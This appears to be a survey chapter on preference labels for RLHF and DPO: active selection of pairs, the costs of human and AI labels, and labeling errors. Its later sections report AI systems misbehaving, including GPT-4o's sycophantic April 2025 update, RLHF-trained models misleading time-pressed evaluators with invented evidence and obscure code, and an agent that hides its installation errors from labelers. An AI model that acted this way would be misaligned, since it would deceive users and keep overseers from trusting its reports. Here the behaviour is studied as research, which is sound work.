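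The judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers. The other columns give the percentage-point improvement over the starting model, on four benchmarks for the model trained with DPO and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

| Rule | Score gap | DPO improvement | Reward model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
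| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

InfoMax, which chooses the most uncertain pairs, did worse than random selection for DPO but about as well for the reward model. It often picked answers from small, erratic models, and even the preferred answers in its pairs averaged only 3.7 out of 5. DPO trains the policy toward the preferred answer, so a pair of mediocre answers is poor training data. A reward model can still learn from such a pair because it only has to score the answers.

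This distinction may help explain the success at Google DeepMind, where the labeler judged uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, while the policy also trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers. Each task therefore had suitable pairs, whereas with DPO the labeled pair has to serve both purposes. This explanation fits the results of all three studies, but none of them tested it.

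For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random ones. For reward models, selection saved far fewer labels. In five repeat runs, the two rules improved the reward model by an average of 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 points for random pairs in the table. The gain over random pairs in the original runs may therefore have come partly from luck or tuning.

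Much of the DPO gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which DRTS added 25.9 points and random pairs added 7.7. On grade-school math, DRTS added 5.5 points and random pairs added 2.4. Random pairs did very well with two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, once the dataset was large. The team also searched a grid of 12 settings for the active rules. A developer would struggle to do this with human labels because each setting can lead to different pairs to label.

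The best DPO result required no preference judgments. It came from pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version and assuming the larger model's were better. This raised benchmark scores by 13.7 points, but the same pairs improved the reward model by only 10. A developer who needs only a clear contrast for DPO may therefore not have to buy labels, but one who needs a reliable reward model probably does.

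Oh and colleagues' rule also favored wide gaps but did not have the same success. Melikidze and colleagues estimated the gaps with a strong reward model and chose among answers from 30 different models. Results became much worse when they kept only the 15 largest models, but a pool of the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. A single policy's answers may not differ enough for this kind of selection to help. But generating answers from so many models took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the selection and the updates to the ensemble.

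### Pairs too close to call

If the aim is an accurate reward model, it may be better to collect more labels for near ties than for wide gaps. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues that a pair needs no more labels once its winner is clear, even if the estimate of its reward gap is uncertain. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range, from 1 to 5, is positive, so the winner is clear. The second ranges from −0.3 to 0.7, so either response could be the winner.

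Their rule labels the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty:

margin of error − |estimated gap|

This is −1 for the pair with the gap of 3 and 0.3 for the other. In a simple case with d independent gaps, one of size ε and the rest of size 1, a rule that only reduces the largest margin of error needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner, while the new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 gaps and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs about 10,000 labels and the new rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

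*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) similarly found that, in ordinary classification tasks, active learning worked best when it targeted disagreement about the most likely label.

However, a good policy may not require identifying every winner. When the gap is 0.1, labelers choose the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so identifying it takes many labels. A policy that chooses the wrong answer loses just 0.1. The rule therefore uses the most labels where a mistake matters least to the policy, though those labels may still be useful if they also improve the reward model's scores for other answers.

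Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model turned each answer into a list of features, and only a simple scoring layer learned from the labels, 50 at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on the comparisons the rule selected predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other rules. They were also better at picking the best of eight answers, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy against these reward models, and they say the effect on the final language model remains an open question.

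A test of their more elaborate method on artificial data shows how focusing on uncertainty can backfire. Of 100 pairs, 40 were near ties that all depended on the same feature. A rule that always chose the pair closest to 50% concentrated on those 40 and learned little about the other features. It did significantly worse than random selection, which covered all the features.

### Choosing pairs before any labels arrive

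Most of these rules use the labels from earlier pairs to choose the next ones, but developers often send labelers one large batch. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) choose the whole batch in advance. They generate many answers to each prompt with the reference policy, then solve an optimization problem to set how often to sample each possible pair for labeling. Unlike most earlier designs, theirs is meant to improve the final policy under the KL-penalized objective, not just the reward model's accuracy.

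In a simplified version of the calculation, quality depends on two features, the number of sources and the tone. Available pairs differ either by two sources or by one step in tone. Because the difference in sources is twice as large, a label on a sources pair carries four times as much information about its feature as a label on a tone pair. If errors in the two features harm the policy equally, the best design gives a third of the labels to sources and two thirds to tone. If errors in tone do four times as much harm, tone gets 80%.

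The full method does this for all the directions in which the policy's parameters can vary. Han, Goyal and Ma prove upper and lower bounds that depend on the choice of pairs in the same way, so no other design could do fundamentally better in their model. In DPO experiments on movie reviews and Anthropic's data, their designs consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules.

This suits the way human labeling usually works, but all the answers come from the reference policy. If that policy almost never invents sources, even an ideal design can include few answers with invented sources. The design can make a first round of labels more useful, but it doesn't replace labels on what the policy being trained does later.

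### Selection with real labelers

Choosing informative pairs may help less when humans do the labeling, because a pair that looks informative may also be one on which people disagree. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) ran its main experiments on control tasks, such as simulated robot movements, with perfectly consistent artificial labels. When it used labels from crowdworkers instead, none of the methods tested did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the crowdworkers' choices well. The paper's own method assumes a single labeler, and the paper leaves the case of several labelers to future work.

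These were not language tasks, and Zhao and Jun did find a benefit with human labels on text. But their test used existing labels, so the result doesn't account for labelers tiring of hard cases or taking longer over them. None of these studies has shown that active selection produces a better policy for the same money when people label a language model's answers as it trains.

A developer can also choose who labels each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, describes rules that select the comparison and the annotator together. For a pair of answers about drug interactions, one label from a pharmacist may establish which answer is better when several labels from other people would not.

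## What a label costs and when an AI can supply it

Whether one label from a pharmacist is a better purchase than several from other people depends on what each costs and how long it takes to arrive. Most published prices cover only the labeler's pay, but the developer also pays for the checking that makes a label reliable and for the time of the staff who run the project.

### What the published prices cover

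Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a human comparison costs $0.67, based on reading 304 words at $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate leaves out setup, rater training and the higher rates of experts. Later papers treat it as an amount actually paid. For example, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) write in *Balancing the Budget* that each comparison cost Lee's team $0.67. At the same rate, a comparison with 800 words to read would cost $1.76. Preference training often makes answers longer, so labels on a trained model's answers may cost more than labels on the original model's.

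Liu and colleagues report that the human labels behind their Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models cost $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label. Some of these researchers also labeled pairs without pay, so a developer who hired people for all the work might pay more.

The highest of these prices, $1.30, comes from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026). The paper took it from an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to try to provoke harmful answers from language models. That sum works out to $1.54 for each of the roughly 39,000 samples in the project's paper, or $1.33 for each of the 45,000 in the public dataset. But each sample was a whole conversation, so $1.30 is only a rough guide to the price of one comparison.

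None of these prices covers expert raters. If, for example, a specialist earned $100 an hour and needed ten minutes to compare a pair, the comparison would cost $16.67, or 25 times Lee and colleagues' estimate. A developer therefore can't use crowdworker prices to budget for medical or legal comparisons.

### Checking, waiting and staff time

Checking raises the price of every label that the developer keeps. Suppose n people judge each pair for a payment of p each, staff time adds s per pair, and the developer discards a fraction d of the pairs as too unclear. The cost of each usable pair is then

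(n·p + s) / (1 − d)

With three labelers paid $0.67 each, $0.50 of staff time per pair and a fifth of the pairs discarded, each pair kept costs $3.14, nearly five times the payment for one judgment. The $0.50 could be $5,000 of a manager's time spread over 10,000 pairs. Budget studies usually leave out staff time. *Distill or Annotate?* (Kang, Xu and Ritter, 2023) treats engineers' salaries as a fixed cost, even for the time they spend managing labelers.

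The time needed to collect labels depends on the size of the operation. Skywork had fewer than 20 labelers, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At 2,500 a week, 20,000 labels take eight weeks. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, or about 100,000 a week. At that rate, 20,000 would take a day or two.

If training continues during a long delay, the labels will also be out of date when they arrive. A small team can avoid this by pausing training until the labels arrive, but it loses that time.

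### AI labels on the same pairs

An AI labeler removes most of the delay and nearly all of the expense of human labeling. Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether AI labels are good enough, because they changed only the labels. They trained two reward models on the same existing pairs of answers, one with the original human labels and the other with labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a smaller PaLM 2 policy against each reward model. To reduce the labeler's bias toward whichever answer came first, they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

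Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. On a test of harmlessness, they rated 88% of answers from the policy trained with AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels.

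The labeler didn't have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve on human labels alone, though Lee and colleagues thought other ways of combining them might.

Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no reward model. The AI labeler scored each new answer from 1 to 10 while the policy trained, so its judgments always applied to the current model's outputs. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy trained through a reward model, with an AI labeler of the same size. For a developer worried about outdated labels, the main attraction of AI feedback may be that they can afford to label every new answer, which would be impossible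 with people. But the policy then optimizes directly against the AI's judgment, including its mistakes.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06. In the 2026 study by Banerjee and colleagues, a judgment by Qwen-3-32B, an open model, cost about $0.0003. The models and prompts differ, but a developer can now afford to ask an AI about the same pair many times.

### What equal budgets bought

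Banerjee and colleagues compared human-labeled and AI-labeled datasets of equal cost instead of equal size. They trained three open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset, then used DPO to train it on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

For the AI-labeled data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the conversations or posts and two answers to each. Qwen-3-32B judged every pair 32 times, and the majority decided the label. Each pair cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization, with judging accounting for about 99% of the cost. The human data came from existing public datasets, which the researchers priced at $1.30 a pair.

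A budget of $100 therefore bought 76 human-labeled pairs or about 9,800 AI-labeled ones for helpfulness. The team tested both sources at budgets of $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. It also tested a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 pairs, but only for human data. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers from the test set.

At every budget up to $1,000, AI-labeled data did at least as well as human data. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars on helpfulness and the first $100 on summaries, after which results leveled off or declined. On helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, when models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset labeled by people with explicit guidelines, beat the best AI-labeled result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data did not catch up for any of the three models.

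Small amounts of human data could even do harm. The table shows how often Qwen's summaries won after training on human pairs.

| Human pairs | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

A developer who bought 3,000 human preference pairs for $3,900 would have ended with a worse model than it started with. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages an ability the model already has before the model learns anything better. The other two models could hardly summarize before training, so they had little ability to lose.

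The source of the human labels also mattered. One dataset, SHP, infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments. All three models performed worse after training on it than before, even though the team had filtered the data by topic and score. Comments may get votes for humor or visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments differ from an assistant's answers.

Splitting $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data, did not help either. In nearly every case, the average result was worse than with the better source alone. For Llama on summaries, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, while human data alone won 59% and AI-labeled data alone won 72%. AI-labeled pairs are so cheap that they outnumbered human ones in every mixture except the 99% split for summaries. For helpfulness, the 95% split bought 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 AI-labeled ones,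 and the 99% split bought 9,900 and nearly 13,000. So the experiment doesn't test whether a few well-chosen human labels would improve a large AI-labeled dataset.

### How far these results carry over

These results may not apply to a developer whose model is already capable, because the three models started with little or no training as assistants. Much of their early gain probably came from learning to answer in the right form and stop at the right point. The AI-labeled data also taught them to imitate a model that had already learned this, and the price does not include the cost of developing that model.

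The models also received very little training on the smallest human datasets. With two passes over the data in batches of 16, 76 pairs allow about ten updates at each stage, while 9,800 allow more than 1,200. Some of the difference at low budgets could therefore come from the number of updates rather than the quality of the labels. The decline at high budgets may be due to overtraining. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the AI-labeled budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The team kept λ at 0.1 throughout, so a shorter run or a tighter limit might have avoided the decline.

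The win rates come from an AI judge, which could favor models trained on another AI's choices. The judge agreed with two of the paper's authors on 72% and 76% of helpfulness comparisons, and the two authors agreed with each other on 80%. But this check covered only 50 comparisons per task, so these figures could be off by more than ten points.

All the pairs were offline, so nobody labeled outputs from the models being trained, even though earlier experiments found that labeling such outputs helped most. This is the study's biggest gap for a developer deciding whether to collect fresh labels. The study is good evidence that a developer starting from a raw model should try AI-labeled data first, but weak evidence about whether people should judge the answers of a model already trained on such data.

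### Cheap labels with a consistent error

AI labels can work better than human labels at small budgets and worse at large ones because their errors are more consistent. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer answers with a real source to answers with none. The true figure is near 50%, and the AI labeler's preference rate is off by five percentage points. For $130, the developer can buy 100 human labels at $1.30 each or 13,000 AI labels at one cent each. The human estimate has a typical random error of five points. The AI estimate has almost no random error but is still five points off. Human labels are therefore more accurate only if the developer spends more than $130. If the AI's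 bias were only one point, that threshold would be $3,250.

This assumes that human labelers have no bias of their own, which is often untrue. It also covers only one question, while a reward model has to learn thousands at once. But it explains how human labels can take a budget of thousands of dollars to match AI labels, and then keep improving results after AI labels have stopped doing so.

Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with older models. They asked whether a developer with a fixed budget should buy more human labels for a small model or rent computers to train a large model for the small one to copy. With a few hundred dollars to spend, copying was nearly always better. On a paraphrase recognition task, copying brought the small model to 80.9% accuracy for $161, while reaching the same accuracy with human labels cost $1,980. With $17,443 of human labels, however, the small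 model reached 87.5%, which was higher than the large model's accuracy.

### How people can guide an AI labeler

The Skywork project used human labels to guide an AI labeler rather than just adding them to the training data. Liu and colleagues had people check a small set of pairs, using search engines and AI assistants where needed. They then trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each error the reward model made, they searched a pool of unchecked pairs for similar cases and had several language models label those.

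The team retrieved more similar cases when the reward model made a larger mistake. It retrieved eight if the model gave the human-preferred answer a 50% chance of winning or less, four at 60%, and one at 90%. When the language models labeled these pairs, their instructions included similar examples with human labels. The team repeated this cycle eight times.

It then processed tens of millions of further pairs without human labelers, using a second reward model trained on only the human-checked pairs. A pair could enter the dataset with its original label if this second model and either the main reward model or the AI labelers agreed with that label. The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. People who reviewed samples agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

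Liu and colleagues say people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, or less than 2%. The real share may be smaller, because 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months comes to only about 80,000 to 120,000. At $0.10 to $0.70 each, 100,000 labels would have cost $10,000 to $70,000.

These few labels made a large difference. In a test of the first cycle, filtering by AI alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. After eight cycles, the reward model scored 83.0 with the full method and 74.5 without human guidance. The new reward model also produced a better policy. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four tests of chat ability before reinforcement learning. Training against an earlier Skywork reward model of about the same size lowered the average to 31.6, but training against the new one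 raised it to 40.9.

An AI can label some kinds of pairs more reliably than others. Without human guidance, the language models matched the human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human-labeled examples chosen for each pair, they matched 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. The comparison favors methods that use AI, since the people who made the checked labels also had AI tools. Still, Liu and colleagues found that language models with search were more efficient than people at checking facts, mathematics and code. They also found that some pairs required specialist knowledge to label.

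Liu and colleagues also plan how to spend $50,000 when human labels cost $0.50, guided AI labels $0.05 and automatic filtering $0.01. They suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs. But the 500,000 AI labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000, leaving nothing for filtering. The budget would cover 50,000 human labels, 250,000 guided AI labels and 1.25 million filtered pairs.

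This success is consistent with the poor results from mixing in the study by Banerjee and colleagues, where each human pair was one more training example, usually among a larger number of AI-labeled ones. At Skywork, one human label could influence many AI labels, and the team put human effort where the reward model was failing. A developer who can afford only a few thousand human labels will probably get more from them by using them as Skywork did.

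### Does human data cost more than compute?

If human data were the largest expense in training, a developer would have a strong reason to regularize harder before buying more. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that the industry spent about 3.1 times as much on human data as on compute in 2024. They added up the revenue of labeling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, and divided the total by the compute cost of the final training runs of models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

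The two totals do not cover the same work. The companies' revenue includes labels for other models and other kinds of AI, as well as data that developers bought and never used. The compute total leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and the cost of building data centers. The conclusion reverses if the developers' full spending on compute was more than 3.1 times the cost of those final runs, and experiments can easily add that much. Banerjee and colleagues used about 9,650 GPU-hours for their whole study. At the hourly rate that Kang and colleagues assumed for the same type of GPU, this would cost about $18,000, which is more than the largest data budget in the study.

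Zhu and Kang also say that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor, which reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million in annualized revenue. But Mercor's growth would add only $99 million to a total that includes about $870 million from Scale AI. It could have multiplied the total by 88 only if the other companies had almost no revenue in 2023. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would be a poor measure of growth in total spending.

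Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume that each training example costs $100. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of compute, so the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute, a ratio of 167. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the compute at $10 an example, but at $0.67, MiniMax's data would cost $94,000, less than a fifth of its compute. The examples were also reinforcement learning problems, which an expert may need to write and solve, rather than comparisons of two answers. A developer should not use these ratios to budget for preference labels.

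Training a small model costs far less than collecting human labels for it. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that training cost between $0.00002 and $0.0003 per example, against $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation. At the higher training cost, one DPO run on 10,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model costs $3, while the human labels cost $5,000 to $10,000. These runs updated only small add-on weights and generated no new answers, so training a much larger model with reinforcement learning would cost far more.

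At these prices, a small developer can try ten values of λ for about $30. Finding the best one costs more because somebody has to judge the results. Measuring each value's win rate to within about five points would take 400 human judgments, which comes to $2,680 for all ten values at $0.67 a judgment. The labels needed to tune λ may therefore cost about 90 times as much as the training runs.

### Demonstrations or preferences

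A developer can also spend the money on demonstrations, which are good answers written for the model to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a budget between demonstrations and preference pairs in more than 1,000 training runs, using four tasks, models of up to 8 billion parameters and up to 20,000 examples. They trained on the demonstrations first and then on the pairs with DPO.

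With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger datasets, results generally improved as the share of preference pairs rose. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations hurt performance, especially in mathematics. The untrained model often answered a problem with a single number, while the preferred answers worked through it step by step. DPO penalizes movement away from the starting model, so it discouraged the step-by-step format. Lowering λ to weaken this penalty helped slightly. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations helped much more, raising performance on grade-school mathematics by 15% to 20%. When regularization keeps a model close to a poor starting point, a few demonstrations can improve it more than weaker regularization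 or additional comparisons.

The best way to divide a budget between demonstrations and preference labels also depends on their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each demonstration from GPT-4o, about twice the $0.0011 they paid for each AI preference label. They then recalculated the results with demonstrations costing between a fifth and ten times as much as a preference label. At most of these prices, preference labels were the better purchase after some initial demonstrations. Demonstrations remained the better purchase only when they were much cheaper than preference labels or the budget was small.

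Wang and colleagues found that the exact split often matters little. With 5,000 to 15,000 examples, between 55% and 75% of the possible range gave results within 10% of the best on most tasks. They suggest testing five splits on a small model and using the middle of the range that works. When they applied this to larger models, the chosen split came within 5% of the best result in 94.3% of cases. Where labels are expensive, though, even a loss of this size can be worth avoiding, because making it up may take several times as many comparisons of the same kind.

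## Errors that more human labels do not correct

More comparisons help only if the labelers, on average, prefer the better answer. Suppose a question has a correct answer with caveats and a wrong answer that sounds confident, and 60% of labelers would choose the wrong one. With 100 labels, the developer's estimate of that share has a margin of about ten points, and there is a 3% chance that the wrong answer doesn't win a majority. With 10,000 labels, the margin is one point and the wrong answer is almost certain to win. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the extra 9,900 labels only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

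More labels do help when errors are random. If 70% of labelers would choose the correct answer but misclicks reverse a random quarter of the labels, 60% of the recorded labels still favor it. The log-odds for the correct answer fall from 0.85 to 0.41 but stay positive, and more labels make that preference easier to detect.

Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't reveal a mistake that the labelers share, because the same people supply those labels. In the first example, a reward model that scores the wrong answer higher matches 60% of the held-out labels, while one that scores the correct answer higher matches only 40%.

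Labelers tend to make mistakes on the same items. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Single judgments were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 people per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority vote of five people would have been right about 90% of the time.

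### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, shows how such an error can get through testing. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

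The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which no release test measured. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

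OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the clicks contributed to the fault. The live comparison is more relevant to the choice between collecting new labels and regularizing harder. Users in that comparison approved of the new model's own answers, even though this kind of fresh feedback corrects a reward model's mistakes in other cases. A larger sample of similar users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in launching. Its planned changes included testing for sycophancy and committing to block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

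### When the labels reward agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference labels make a policy more sycophantic. They assume unlimited labels, so a lack of data can't be the cause. For each pair of answers, one endorsing a user's false belief and one correcting it, labelers prefer the endorsement with probability P, which has log odds ln(P/(1 − P)). When the Bradley–Terry model holds and these log odds are positive on average, the reward favors agreement on average, and light optimization makes the policy more sycophantic.

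The reward can favor correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, where the belief is dangerous. The average log-odds of agreement winning are then about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Because the researchers told the model whether to agree, the percentage could differ for answers that a policy gives without that instruction. Still, a developer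 could use the same test to find the prompts on which its own reward model favors agreement.

### Answers that labelers lack time to check

Labelers can also approve a wrong answer because they lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, the model wrote programs and received a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

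Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
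| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

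The reading result has since come into doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward model never received the passage. The policy could rarely find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the policy could learn little except persuasion. When the researchers supplied the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

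The critics attribute the original failure to the missing text, but their experiments don't fully support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model or prompting may also have mattered. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were cut off, but they didn't rerun that task.

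The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. On that reading, the study is good evidence about training against a judge who can't verify the answers, but weak evidence about RLHF in general.

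*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace test set, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Labelers who see only part of the work

Giving labelers more time doesn't help if they never see the evidence. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show the user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. A labeler who sees no message about a package can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried.

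Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −4, and no attempt 0. Attempts succeed half the time, so an agent that reports errors averages 2 and one that hides them averages 1. The labeler thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means no attempt was made, and so values it at −0.8. The agent that hides errors then appears to average 2.6. Training will favor hiding errors unless the labeler puts the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

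Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy that looks best to the labeler. If that policy is not the best one, it must either make its results look better than they are or sacrifice quality to make a good impression. An agent does the latter when it fills the log with details nobody wants because a skeptical labeler would otherwise assume it had skipped the work.

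A developer could try to correct for what labelers can't see by modeling what they believe happened. In four small simulations, this produced the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did. The simulations assumed that the developer knew the labelers' beliefs exactly. Even with that knowledge, different rewards can produce identical choices. In the example above, success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the labeler would mind the hiding. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap labels on partial logs with some expensive labels from people who see everything.

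### Disagreement without error

Labelers sometimes split 60–40 without either side being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside ties and pairs with only slight preferences, they found that people disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Taste or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements in a sample they examined by hand. For example, people disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better.

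Standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when trained on every individual label. Zhang and colleagues' alternative, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, was better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a simulation, one model's score defines the gold reward, so there is a definite point at which quality starts to fall. With people, the gold reward depends on whose preferences count and how the developer combines them. If 60% of users want the short answer about necklaces and 40% want the long one, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 from an even start will give the short one 98% of the time. This helps the majority at the minority's expense, and more labels can't settle whether it is an improvement. The developer has to decide, perhaps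 by having the model ask what the user wants. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

A 60–40 split can come from misclicks, a shared mistake or a difference in taste, and you can't tell which from the count alone. Asking the same people again helps identify misclicks, because those will change while firm tastes and shared mistakes will mostly stay. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends such retests after finding that identical content received ratings across the entire scale.

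Some choices may reflect little preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then sometimes presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. The swaps came after the choice, so they don't show that the original labels were wrong. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set. Reversing labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward model's ability to separate good answers from bad, while reversing them on the clearest pairs did much less damage.

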